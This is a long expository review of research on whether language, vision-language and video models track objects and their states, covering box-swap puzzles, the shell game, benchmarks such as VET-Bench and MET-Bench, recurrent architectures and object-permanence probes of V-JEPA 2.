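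A model with a running record would rewrite both boxes as soon as it read the swap. Oh and Demberg argue that models instead keep the original pairs and redirect the lookup when they answer. If the boxes carry the tags 0, 1 and 2, swapping R and S exchanges the tags that the model looks up for those two boxes and leaves the tag for T alone:

$$0 \to 1, \qquad 1 \to 0, \qquad 2 \to 2$$

Box R has tag 0. The swap maps 0 to 1, and the sock has had tag 1 since the opening sentences.

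Oh and Demberg copied activations between runs of Gemma-2-9B to see where each piece of information affected the answer. The first mention of the sock affected the answer almost directly, not through an updated record of Box R. Copying activations from the full stop after the swap clearly affected the answer about only one box, whereas a fully updated record should have affected the answers about the other boxes too. Copying them from the colon just before the answer affected the answers about all three boxes, but this is weaker evidence because a model with a running record would also have computed its answer by then.

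The researchers then searched for the attention heads responsible. With only 38 of the model's 672 heads working normally and the rest fixed at their average outputs, the model was right 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads gave 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects.

One group of these heads selects where to attend. When Oh and Demberg gave this group the attention pattern from a text with the two boxes in the opposite order, the rabbit's score rose by 6.79. Changing only the objects in the other text had almost no effect. Shifting the heads' queries from one tag to the other moved their main focus to the other pair in 47% of cases. Shifting the keys to match reduced this to 12%, as expected if the heads compare tags.

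Similarly small sets of heads recovered most of the performance in three other models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The comparison of tags is less general, since in the two Llama models changing the queries did little and shifting both sides did not cancel the effect.

The main experiments also used a single swap, and this method gets difficult with a longer series. Suppose the text swaps R with S and then S with T. To find what is in T, the model has to trace the swaps backwards, from T to S and then to R, which started with the rabbit. Following the swaps in the order of the text wrongly gives the sock, because the first swap doesn't involve T and the second leads to S, which started with the sock. Oh and Demberg found consistent results with more boxes and a distracting extra swap, but they leave longer series to future work.

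### Networks that do compute the current state

Board games provided the best early evidence that networks can keep a running record. As Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) recount in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, networks trained on lists of Othello moves developed internal representations of the board, which supported predictions even for positions that no real game could reach. A network that predicts Othello moves benefits from tracking the position after every move because the position determines which moves are legal, whereas in a text about the contents of boxes, what is in Box 1 may not matter until the last line.

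Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to give the order of a set of objects after every one of a series of shuffles. Even these networks showed no sign of working through the series one shuffle at a time. They merged neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then merged the pairs:

$$a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$$

Each round of merging doubles the number of shuffles covered, so eight shuffles take three rounds. Some networks first worked out whether the series amounted to an odd or even number of two-object swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used merging to choose among the rest. Such a network can keep its record of the order up to date at every step without deriving each order from the previous one.

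Recurrent networks come closer to that picture, because they carry a state of fixed size from token to token and can't go back to the text. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares small recurrent networks with transformers on series of variable updates. Both were trained on series of 8 to 256 updates and tested on series of up to 64,000. When each update set a variable to a stated value or added a number to its old value, the recurrent networks made no errors at any length. The transformers got worse on series longer than those in training, some immediately and others at about ten times the training length. When variables swapped values, the transformers did not fully learn the task even at the training lengths. The recurrent networks learned it at those lengths but failed on much longer series.

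A recurrent state is not enough, however. The same paper tested a 7-billion-parameter model that combines recurrent and attention layers and was trained on general text, not these puzzles. It did no better than chance on swap puzzles of any length. Whether a network uses its capacity to keep a running record seems to depend on its training.

Drożdż and Heilbron found good tracking in much smaller models than Kim and Schuster did. They wrote short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, and asked where one object ended up. A model with 410 million parameters matched people, and two with about 70 billion were nearly perfect. People's accuracy on open questions fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest they saw. Giving the objects nonsense names made little difference to the models' accuracy, so they weren't relying on where such objects usually go.

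These tests measure only answers, and a model could produce all of them by reconstruction. "Where is the key?" may also be easier than "What is in Box 1?", because the answer will often be the last place the story mentions with the key. The comparison with people also needs care, because they had at most 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer, whereas a transformer can attend to every earlier word as it answers.

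### How larger and newer models fail

After an update, old values remain available to a language model and compete with the current one, which would not happen if the model overwrote its record each time. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, repeatedly changed the value of one variable and asked for the latest. Of 333 wrong answers by Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o also returned old values when there were 64 of them, although it was always right on texts of the same length without the changes.

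Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the chance of copying a value equals the share of attention it receives. If the current value has a match score of $s_c$ and the $k$ old ones have scores $s_1$ to $s_k$, then

$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the current value's score is 3 higher than each old value's. The current value gets 83% of the attention when there are four old values, but only 24% when there are 64, although its score hasn't changed.

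When Qwen answered with an old value, a probe at the point of answering still gave the current value an average probability of 85%, so the information wasn't lost. Shifting attention from the old values to the current one raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42% to 89%, though this required a program to identify the current value beforehand. The probe result doesn't establish that the model keeps a running record and fails to use it, because the probe reads the activations after the question, by which time a model that reconstructs the current value would also have found it.

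Frontier models handle simple overwriting much better than long chains of dependent changes, which they often get wrong. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software files among 16 slots, with some operations cancelled, and asked models what one slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of 40 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18. Claude reached its output limit without answering on nine others. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt stated the final contents.

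All 31 answers that Opus completed described tracing the slot backwards through the log, the direction the two swaps above required. Six of the nine answers that ran out of space had started to simulate all 16 slots forwards. Opus too was reconstructing the answer in writing, and keeping a full running record seems to have taken more space.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* reports results for the newer models Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well when each update stated the new value. They fell to chance level somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens when updates swapped values or added to them. These scores can't show what happens inside the models, but the failures occur on updates that depend on earlier ones, where collecting the relevant sentences isn't enough.

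### Whether reconstruction counts as tracking

A bank that stored only transactions and added them up whenever you asked for your balance would still be tracking your money. By the same reasoning, a model that can always work out what is in Box 1 is tracking its contents, regardless of where it stores the information. Kim and Schuster similarly argue that the fair comparison is with a person who can reread the text, because few people could remember seven boxes through twelve operations. A person rereading the text would also reconstruct the answer.

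However, tracking means keeping a record attached to an object, and these models keep only a list of sentences. They may not represent the fact that Box 0 is now empty until someone asks about it. An assistant that is supposed to refill empty boxes would have to keep asking itself about each one, and each time it would have to go back over a longer text with more old values competing for attention.

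The bank comparison is persuasive as long as the bank gets the sums right for each customer. The removal tag isn't tracking, however good the average score, because it follows a word. It is like a bank that closes every Smith's account when one Smith leaves. Redirecting the lookup after a swap does better, since the model finds the particular object that the swap put in Box R. That kind of reconstruction should count as tracking, but it is done by the model and the text together.

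Losing the text should therefore destroy the record. Kim and Schuster kept their texts short enough to fit in the models' context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once, and warned that their results don't apply to longer ones. An agent that works for days may have to drop or summarise its early history. If the summary leaves out "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the agent can't work out where the apple is by rereading it. A summary that lists the current contents avoids the problem, as the perfect scores on Guo and colleagues' final states suggest.

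A tester with access to a model's activations can check directly which method it uses. The tester lets the model read the whole box text, then blocks the question and answer from attending to anything before the sentence describing the last operation. A model with a running record would have the contents of every box in the activations for that sentence, so it could still answer questions about any of them. If the probes on CodeLlama and Llama are a good guide, those two models could answer questions about the apple that had just moved, but about very little else.

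## Testing whether a model can follow one of several identical objects

In the shell game, someone puts a ball under one of several identical opaque cups, slides pairs of cups into each other's places, and asks where the ball is. A model watching a video of the game has to see each swap, work out which cups it involved, and combine it with all the earlier ones. In the box task, by contrast, the text stated every swap, and the model could go back to it when needed.

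The cups look alike and end up in the same row of places, so only a cup's path through the video connects the one that covered the ball to one of those now on the table. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, give a condition under which the path leaves no doubt:

$$2d < \Delta$$

Here $d$ is the furthest any cup moves from one frame to the next, and $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between two cups. Suppose $\Delta$ is 10 centimetres and $d$ is 4 centimetres. In the next frame, each cup is within 4 centimetres of its old position, and every other cup is at least 6 centimetres from that position, so matching each old position to the nearest cup always finds the same cup.

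### Five swaps by hand

Call the cups A, B and C, and put the ball under A.

| Swap | Left | Middle | Right | Where the ball is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | Left |
| 1. Left and middle | B | A | C | Middle |
| 2. Middle and right | B | C | A | Right |
| 3. Left and middle | C | B | A | Right |
| 4. Left and right | A | B | C | Left |
| 5. Left and middle | B | A | C | Middle |

Real cups have no letters on them, so a photograph taken after any of these swaps would look the same. Counting how often each pair moved isn't enough to find the ball, because the order of the swaps matters. If the fifth swap came before the fourth, the ball would end up on the left. Missing one swap can also lead to the wrong answer. Without the second swap, the ball would end up on the right.

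A person can play the game without the whole table by remembering where the ball is and updating that after each swap.

### What happened when the clues disappeared

Liu and Lee's test, VET-Bench, came out in March 2026. It has 50 computer-generated cup games and 50 card games in which a queen turns face down alongside two other cards. Each video lasts about 12 seconds and has three objects and five swaps. No single frame shows where the target is or which two objects are changing places.

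Models had looked much better on the Perception Test, an older collection of real recordings, where Gemini-3-Pro got 80% of the cup games right. But that score mostly measured something other than tracking. Liu and Lee found that some games used transparent cups or cups that looked different from one another, and a few videos continued until someone lifted the cups. On the 107 games without such clues, the model's accuracy was 36.45%. On the 65 of these with three cups and at least one swap, it was 30.77%, slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

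On VET-Bench, none of the existing models did much better than chance. Most were nearly perfect when the cups didn't move, but accuracy fell sharply after a single swap and soon reached chance. The models did no better with two cups, where they only needed to know whether the number of swaps was odd or even. A system that only assigns labels would produce this pattern, since it could report where the ball was in the opening frames but would have no record of the ball's position to update as the cups moved.

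The models' explanations suggest that they failed in different ways. Kimi-K2.5 reported that the cups "return to their original positions", which is true of the row but not of the individual cups. Gemini-3-Pro listed specific swaps and updated the ball's position correctly after each one, but some of those swaps were not in the video. The Gemini 3 models also reported swaps in videos that had none. They could follow the ball through a list of swaps but did not perceive the motion accurately.

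### Seeing a swap and combining it with the others

In *MET-Bench*, Cohen and Mooney (2025) separated these two abilities. They told models which of three shells a ball started under, then gave them ten swaps. Each swap was either a line of text such as "1 swap 2" or a picture showing which shells traded places.

Models that answered immediately still guessed when the task was given as text, which requires no vision. GPT-4o was right 33.0% of the time. When it wrote out its reasoning step by step, its accuracy rose to 98.2%. It could apply the rule, but not ten times in a row before producing the first word of an answer.

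Showing the swaps as pictures caused a further problem. GPT-4o identified every individual swap correctly, but even with written reasoning it located the ball only 36.6% of the time. When Cohen and Mooney had it turn each picture into text before tracking the ball, its accuracy went back up to 98.2%. Qwen3-VL-235B went from 38.8% to 100% in the same way. These models could identify each swap and combine swaps in writing, but they didn't do both at once.

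Training didn't produce a general tracker either. Rewarding a small model, Gemma 3 4B, for correct answers to the text version raised its accuracy on text from 37.6% to 92.2%, but left it at 27.4% on pictures. Training on pictures instead resulted in 90.4% accuracy on pictures and 39.4% on text. If the model had learned to follow the ball, rather than to process one kind of input, each kind of training should have helped with both.

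### What theory says about answering at once

There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble when a model answers without intermediate steps. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, made the argument for lists of swaps, and Liu and Lee extended it to video:

1. Between one frame and the next, the objects undergo some reordering $\pi_t$, which may be no change at all. The final order is the result of applying all of them in turn: $\pi = \pi_{T-1} \circ \cdots \circ \pi_0$.
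2. For five or more objects, computing this product is as hard as any problem in a class called NC1. Circuits for these problems can get deeper as the input gets longer, in proportion to the logarithm of its length.
3. A transformer has the same number of layers however long the input is. In a single pass it can solve only problems in another class, TC0, which circuits of fixed depth can handle.
4. Most researchers believe that some NC1 problems lie outside TC0, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, any given transformer that answers directly will fail on some sufficiently long games with five objects.

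To show that video is no easier than text, Liu and Lee designed a short clip for each swap of neighbouring objects, in which one object passes above the other. Joining these clips turns any list of swaps into a video. Formally, following five or more identical objects is NC1-complete.

The problem would be much easier if every cup had its own colour. A model could store the colour of the cup that covered the ball and find it in the last frame, without using the frames in between. This would be a visual search, in which a network can check all the cups in parallel.

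The theorem does not explain the failures on VET-Bench, though, because it covers games of unlimited length with five or more objects, and VET-Bench has three objects and five swaps. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists the shell game among the hardest state-tracking problems, which is true only with at least five cups. With two cups, a network only has to track whether the number of swaps is odd or even. With three or four, it can break the problem into a few stages of counting, so a transformer of fixed depth could in principle handle a game of any length.

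A network may not learn to follow one of several identical objects even when trained on the task. Liu and Lee trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on videos of 500 cup games, using only the final answers, and after 60 passes through the videos it still did no better than guessing. Knowing one of the five swaps barely helps predict where the ball ends up, so a model that has learned part of the task gets hardly any reward.

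Long games can also need relatively few layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that it is enough for the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the game's length. The pairwise merging that Li and colleagues found combines 32 swaps in five rounds and 1,024 in ten. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes a method that needs more layers, in which a network works out each state from the one before. Each update moves the state into a deeper layer, until no layers are left.

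### How quickly the results changed

Within months, some closed models could play the game. In October, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Ask About the Right Moment* that GPT-5.5 got 94% of the VET-Bench cup games and 96% of the card games right, while GPT-6.1 got all of them right. On the 107 real cup games without clues, GPT-5.5 scored 68.2% and GPT-6.1 scored 92.5%. Open models from eight families still scored between 22% and 40% on VET-Bench.

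The test videos were public before GPT-6.1 was trained, so it might have memorised the answers. To check, Yang and colleagues generated 56 new card games, and GPT-6.1 got every one right. They also flipped the real cup games left to right, which hardly changed its accuracy (91.3%, compared with 92.2% unflipped). Memorised answers would have been wrong on many of the flipped videos.

Both GPT models reason before they answer, even when the prompt asks only for the answer. GPT-5.5 generated an average of 2,740 reasoning tokens per real cup game, and GPT-6.1 only 125. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from November without this reasoning. It also reports tests on videos with 16 swaps and on Cohen and Mooney's picture version with 50.

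| Model | Answers | VET-Bench cups | VET-Bench cards | 16 swaps on video | 50 swaps in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Directly | 30% | 26% | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol | After reasoning | 84% | 92% | 78% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Directly | 32% | 38% | 42% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | After reasoning | 96% | 100% | 34% | 40% |

GPT-6 Sol gives the cleanest comparison because both of its rows are for the same model. It did no better than guessing without reasoning but played well with it. The two Claude rows are for different models, so something other than reasoning could explain part of the gap between them.

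Claude Opus 5.5's drop to 34% is larger than a build-up of small slips would explain. Suppose a model follows each swap correctly with probability $p$ and has to guess once it has slipped. With three cups, its accuracy after $n$ swaps is

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\,p^{\,n}$$

An accuracy of 96% after five swaps implies that $p$ is about 0.988, which predicts 88% after 16 swaps. The model actually did no better than guessing, so something else must go wrong in longer videos. The same calculation predicts 61% for GPT-6 Sol, which scored 78%. These estimates are rough because each VET-Bench score comes from only 50 videos. Still, the five-swap score predicted the 16-swap score poorly for both models, so a tester should try several lengths.

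Success with cups also doesn't guarantee that a model can follow objects in ordinary video. *TOC-Bench* (2026) contains questions about objects in real recordings, such as how often one disappears or which of two events came first. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 correctly answered 52.5% of the TOC-Bench questions they used, compared with about 30% for guessing. Hardly any of these questions require telling identical objects apart, so the low score suggests that the model has other difficulties following events over time.

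### Writing down the path

Liu and Lee found one remedy in Molmo2, a model that could already track objects. When told to track an object, Molmo2 writes its coordinates every half second. But when they asked where the queen was at the end of the video, it immediately guessed.

Liu and Lee trained the model to write the object's path first and then read the answer from it. The training used 300 artificial examples without video, and one pass through them took three minutes. Accuracy on VET-Bench rose from near chance to 91%. In an example on their project page, the queen starts at horizontal position 500 on a scale of 1,000. It reaches 750 after 3.5 seconds, is back at 500 by about 9.5 seconds and ends at 750, so the model answers "right".

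Such short training without video can't have taught the model to follow cards, so it must have taught the model to use an ability it already had. This is a reason not to conclude from a wrong answer that a model can't track. But the skill didn't extend far. Ye and colleagues measured 70% on cup videos with 16 swaps, and Yang and colleagues measured 32.7% on real cup games. When the model fails, the written path often jumps from one object to an identical neighbour, much as people seem to mix up targets that pass close together.

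### Identifying the cup once and leaving the rest to a tracker

Yang and colleagues split the work between a vision-language model and SAM 2.1, a separate program that follows outlined objects through a video. Their system, Track, Then Bind, plays a cup game as follows:

1. The vision-language model reads the question, decides which objects matter and draws boxes around them.
2. SAM 2.1 follows each cup and gives it a number.
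3. The vision-language model sees the numbered cups and answers one question: which cup is the ball under just after it disappears from view?
4. The system describes in words where that numbered cup ends up, and the vision-language model answers the original question from this description without seeing the video again.

With this system, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 28% to 100% on both VET-Bench games without any training. The improvement depended on when the model was asked for the ball's location. When the researchers kept the same numbered tracks but asked which cup the ball was under at the end, accuracy on the cup game was again 28%. The model also had to answer without the video. When it saw the shuffle alongside the correct description, its accuracy dropped from 100% to 38%, evidently because it relied on its own interpretation of the video over the tracker's.

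On real recordings, which were harder, the system raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 33.6% to 51.4%. The researchers examined 38 errors that came from choosing the wrong cup or from tracking, and the chosen cup's track had not moved to another cup in any of them. Either the model had picked the wrong cup at the start, or the tracker had lost one of the other cups, which made the count from the left wrong. GPT-6.1 scored 71.0% with the system and 92.5% without it, so the tracker helps only a model that can't already do the task.

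### Letting each layer read its own earlier result

Ye and colleagues changed the network itself, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with eight attention layers and 24 layers of another type. In an ordinary attention layer, the keys and values that later tokens read are computed from the layer's input. So if layer 4 computes the ball's position after the first swap, only a deeper layer can use that result when processing the second swap.

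In their version, RecurrentVLM, the keys and values for frames that the model has finished processing come from the layer's output. Leaving out a rescaling step, the change to the keys is

$$k_j = W_K x_j \quad\longrightarrow\quad \tilde{k}_j = W_K z_j$$

where $x_j$ is the layer's input at token $j$, $z_j$ is its output and $W_K$ holds the same learned weights in both cases. The values change in the same way. Layer 4 can now read its own last result, combine it with the current swap and store the new position for the next group of frames.

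The researchers trained RecurrentVLM and an ordinary version of Qwen3.5-4B on the same games. During training, both had to name the ball's position after every group of frames, and both then answered with a single token. The ordinary version got 100% on VET-Bench, which shows that a standard network can learn to follow three cups through five swaps if its training includes the intermediate positions. The training games had at most eight swaps on video and 30 in pictures. On longer games, the ordinary version did much worse than RecurrentVLM, scoring 37% against 91% on videos with 16 swaps and 38% against 99% on pictures with 50 swaps. RecurrentVLM was still right 84% of the time after 100 swaps in pictures.

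Linear probes showed why the ordinary model eventually lost track of the ball. Ye and colleagues trained them to read the ball's position from each layer after each swap. In the ordinary model, the first layer where the position was readable moved one attention layer deeper for about every two swaps, and after about ten swaps the model had no deeper layers left. In RecurrentVLM, the position was readable after the fourth attention layer throughout games of 100 swaps.

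The ordinary model had therefore learned the method that needs more layers, in which successive layers update the state. Merging swaps in pairs would have handled more swaps with the same number of layers, so the limit of ten reflects the method the model learned as well as its depth.

RecurrentVLM learned its method suddenly. At step 1,000 of training, its answer after a swap matched its previous answer updated by that swap only 28% of the time. By step 1,240, it matched 92% of the time, and accuracy on long games rose soon afterwards. This is good evidence that the model applies an update rule rather than recognising whole games from training. After 50 swaps, it was at least 87% accurate for every combination of cups and balls tested, including three balls under five cups.

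RecurrentVLM keeps the latest state but overwrites some information about earlier events. After both versions had trained on general questions from the Perception Test, it scored 5.8 points higher than the other version on one type of question about the result of an action, but 7.7 points lower on questions about the order of events.

Carrying a state forward is not enough if the update ignores order. Merrill and colleagues proved that several popular designs that look recurrent have much the same limits as transformers. Fujii and Yamakita (2026), in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, studied a design whose state changes have the same combined effect in either order, although reversing the fourth and fifth swaps in the table above changes the result. With one layer, it worked out the final order of five objects after 64 swaps only 0.78% of the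 time, about as often as guessing among the 120 possible orders. Adding a term that makes the order of updates matter raised this to 100%. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports 97.3% accuracy on five objects after 256 swaps for a transformer with feedback between tokens, compared with 0.85% without the feedback.

### Where the tracking takes place

All these systems can report where the ball is, but they keep the record in different places. Ye and colleagues located RecurrentVLM's record inside the network by stopping one game midway and copying in the stored keys and values from another. In 98% of cases, the model's later answers followed the second game. Copying only the keys and values from the latest group of frames switched 83% of the answers, and copying the state of the other 24 layers switched none. This meets the strictest criterion from the human experiments, since swapping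 the record changes the behaviour as predicted.

In Track, Then Bind, a tracker called SAM 2.1 keeps a number on a cup, and that number is the record of which cup it is. The vision-language model identifies the right cup once and later reads a sentence about it. Without the tracker, the language model guesses, so the ability to track the cup belongs to the combined system rather than to the language model.

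When a model writes out its reasoning, it is harder to tell whether the network itself tracks the object, because the model produces the text and then reads it. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) examined transformers that write down each intermediate state and found that nearly the same set of components updated the state at every step. In such a network, the weights supply the rule for a swap and the text holds the ball's current position, so neither alone would track the ball.

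*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model's later computation may also not use what the model has written. It suggests comparing the model's own reasoning with a correct version, a slightly corrupted one and irrelevant text of the same length. If irrelevant text helped just as much, the benefit would come from the extra computation rather than from the position stored in the text. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) draws the same distinction and tests agents by replacing their written thoughts while keeping the history of events fixed.

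The five swaps above can serve as a test. After the second swap, the ball is on the right. A tester changes the model's note to say that the ball is on the left, deletes everything after the note and lets the model continue. If the model relies on the note, it will follow the remaining swaps from the wrong place and answer "left". If it keeps the position somewhere else or goes back to the video, it should still answer "middle".

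Outsiders can't edit a closed model's hidden reasoning, but they can often switch it off. Doing so cut GPT-6 Sol's accuracy from 84% to 30%, which suggests that its tracking depends on that reasoning. GPT-6 Sol generated an average of 608 tokens for each VET-Bench video, and Claude Opus 5.5 generated 984. A robot that has to act while the cups are still moving may not have time for that. If so, its developers should test the model with reasoning off, a setting in which the current closed models that Ye and colleagues tested scored near chance.

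## Testing whether a video model keeps an object it cannot see

In a video of the shell game, the ball is out of sight most of the time, but a model can track it by following the visible cup that covers it. When a mug slides behind a cereal packet, nothing visible moves with it. A model with object permanence still represents the mug as existing, ideally in the right place, until it reappears.

Some video models can't answer a question about the mug because they produce no text. One of them, Meta's V-JEPA 2, has an encoder that turns small blocks of video into vectors and a predictor that fills in the vectors of missing blocks. It learned to do this from ordinary, unlabeled video. Researchers test such a model by comparing its predictions with what could be in the missing blocks.

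### Measuring surprise at impossible events

The older method, violation of expectation, comes from experiments in which infants looked longer at impossible events. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to networks, using computer-generated clips in sets of four. In one kind of set, each clip starts with one or two objects. A screen rises and hides them, then drops to show one or two objects. The number of objects stays the same in the two possible clips and changes in the two impossible ones.

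The possible clips contain exactly the same frames as the impossible ones, in different combinations. Suppose a model judges openings and endings separately, giving an opening with $n$ objects the score $a_n$ and an ending with $n$ objects the score $b_n$. The possible clips then have the same total as the impossible ones:

$$(a_1 + b_1) + (a_2 + b_2) = (a_1 + b_2) + (a_2 + b_1)$$

A network that only labels each frame therefore can't do better than chance. It has to relate the ending to the opening.

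For a model that predicts video, the usual measure of surprise is prediction error. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, showed a few frames to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, and had it predict the vectors of the frames that followed. They compared its prediction $\hat z_t$ with the vectors $z_t$ that an encoder produced from the real frames:

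$$S_t = \lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert_1$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The researchers averaged this surprise over each clip and counted the model as right if the impossible clip in each pair had the higher average.

V-JEPA correctly identified the impossible clip in 98% of the IntPhys pairs. Untrained networks, a model that predicts pixels and two models that answer in text all scored close to chance. Garrido and colleagues took greater surprise at the impossible clip to reflect "a correct understanding of the violated concept". They concluded that a network can learn object permanence from ordinary video, without built-in knowledge of objects.

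The models did much worse on *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which has more realistic scenes and longer periods out of sight. In every event, something goes out of view, sometimes because the camera moves. People judged 96% of the clips correctly. V-JEPA scored 54% and V-JEPA 2 scored 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Bordes and colleagues suggest that one reason is the greater demand on short-term memory. These results are for 2025 models and don't show how newer ones would do.

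The 98% is also weaker evidence about hidden objects than it looks. V-JEPA tended to do better with short contexts, such as two frames from which it predicted the next 14. If the ball is still visible in those two frames, the model can predict its return without having kept a record of an already hidden ball. Garrido and colleagues suspected that V-JEPA might perform poorly when a ball disappeared early in the context, but they did not test this.

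In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) first tested V-JEPA 2 on filmed magic tricks, such as a coin leaving a closed hand. At the moments people had rated as surprising, the model's prediction error was no higher than the amount of motion would explain. Either the model made no specific prediction about the coin, or its prediction error did not reveal one. Xie and Alanwar therefore examined the model's prediction for the hidden region directly.

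### Comparing the hidden region with two possible worlds

They call their method a belief probe, and it works like this:

1. Draw a video of a ball moving in a straight line at constant speed, sometimes with other shapes moving above it.
2. Make two versions that are identical up to a chosen frame. After that, the ball carries on in one and vanishes in the other. They differ only in the strip along the ball's path.
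3. Remove this strip from the encoder's input from the chosen frame onwards. The encoder sees the ball for about half a second, and then everything except the strip.
4. Let the predictor fill in the missing vectors, with its weights frozen. Call the result $\hat z$.
5. Run the encoder on each complete version to get $z_{\text{present}}$ and $z_{\text{absent}}$.
6. At the place where the ball should be, check which of the two is closer to $\hat z$.

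Xie and Alanwar made this comparison for 60 scenes and reported P(present), the share of scenes in which the prediction was closer to the version with the ball. P(present) is not the probability the model assigns to the ball being there. Unlike an ordinary probe, the comparison uses no trained classifier, so the result can't come from a classifier that learned the task itself.

A share of scenes doesn't show how close each decision was, so they also measured a signed distance:

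$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}$$

The value of $e$ is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the version with the ball, −1 if it matches the empty version, and 0 if it is equally far from both.

A model without memory would fill the strip with background, which is closer to the empty version, so it wouldn't score 50% on this test. The main control therefore removes the same strip from a video in which no ball ever appears. Another comparison copies the encoder's last view of the ball into the later frames, to show how well a model could do by repeating that view. Some tests also have an exit control, in which a ball leaves the picture just as the hiding begins, so the video includes a ball but gives no evidence of one in the hidden place.

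### What V-JEPA 2 keeps

V-JEPA 2 comes in three sizes. These are the values of P(present) for the middle one, ViT-H, by time since the ball was last visible:

| Test | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| No ball ever drawn | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Copy of the last view | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
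| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| No ball ever drawn | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Copy of the last view | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

ViT-H's prediction favours the moving ball for one step of 0.27 seconds and then favours an empty strip. The other two model sizes switch just as early. If the ball stops before it disappears, the models favour it for longer, but from half a second onwards ViT-H favours it in only 41% of scenes on average, and the other sizes in 13% to 16%. These rates are much lower than freezing the last view would achieve.

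V-JEPA 2 did worst when a visible box closed over the ball, moved and opened again. The ViT-H version's prediction favoured a ball in the box in 5% of scenes after half a second and in none after two seconds. Results were only slightly better when the box stayed still.

A linear probe on the encoder's vectors detected the visible ball every time, even when it was only a few pixels across. This shows that the encoder represents a ball it can see, but the closed box is a better test of whether it remembers one. For the full 3.5 seconds, a probe on the closed box's vectors could tell with 91% to 100% accuracy whether there was a ball inside. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so it can use the frames in which the ball went in, much as a language model can use an earlier sentence. The failure was in the predictor, which had access to the same vectors but made little use of them. When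 Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output for the opened box, it detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later.

"Lost" is still too strong a word for what happens to the moving ball. When P(present) fell from 0.92 to 0.00, $e$ only moved from +0.014 to −0.030, and without a ball it would have been −0.094. A small change pushed nearly every scene across the midpoint. To measure what was left, Xie and Alanwar projected the prediction onto the line between the two versions:

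$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \hat z - z_{\text{absent}},\; z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rangle}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert^2}$$

On this scale, 0 is the empty version and 1 is the version with the ball. After half a second, the prediction for the moving ball scored 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there had been no ball and 0.87 for a copy of the last view. After subtracting the no-ball score from both, the predictor retains about 40% as much of the ball as the copy does. The score depends on where the ball should be, since a ball that had left the picture scored almost the same as no ball. A robot planning from the prediction would still be working from a strip that is closer to the empty version than to the one with the ball.

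The result also depends on how much else the predictor can see. V-JEPA 2 was trained with about 90% of each frame hidden, but the main test hides only the strip. Xie and Alanwar repeated the test with a block hidden in every frame, a random 90% of the surroundings also hidden, and a longer view of the approaching ball. ViT-H then kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, with P(present) between 0.87 and 1.00. The smaller and larger models still lost it almost at once.

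The predictor may fill a gap from whatever surrounds it at the same moment, and use the past only when those surroundings are missing. Consistent with this, in another experiment where the ball came back into view at the end of the clip, the prediction changed only in the step just before its return, and then only from 0.00 to 0.15. The version with visible surroundings is more relevant to a household robot, because a mug behind a packet usually has the rest of the kitchen around it.

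### Models that predict pixels or tokens

VideoMAE reconstructs missing pixels instead of vectors. Its large version kept the biggest ball for about 0.3 seconds, and the smaller versions didn't keep it at all.

Cosmos, from the chip company Nvidia, predicts a video as a sequence of tokens, so Xie and Alanwar compared the probabilities it assigned to tokens showing a box with a ball and tokens showing an empty box. They measured the difference in nats, a unit of log-probability in which each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. When the box stayed in place, the difference favored the ball by 20.7 nats more than in the exit control after one second of hiding, and by 18.7 nats more after two.

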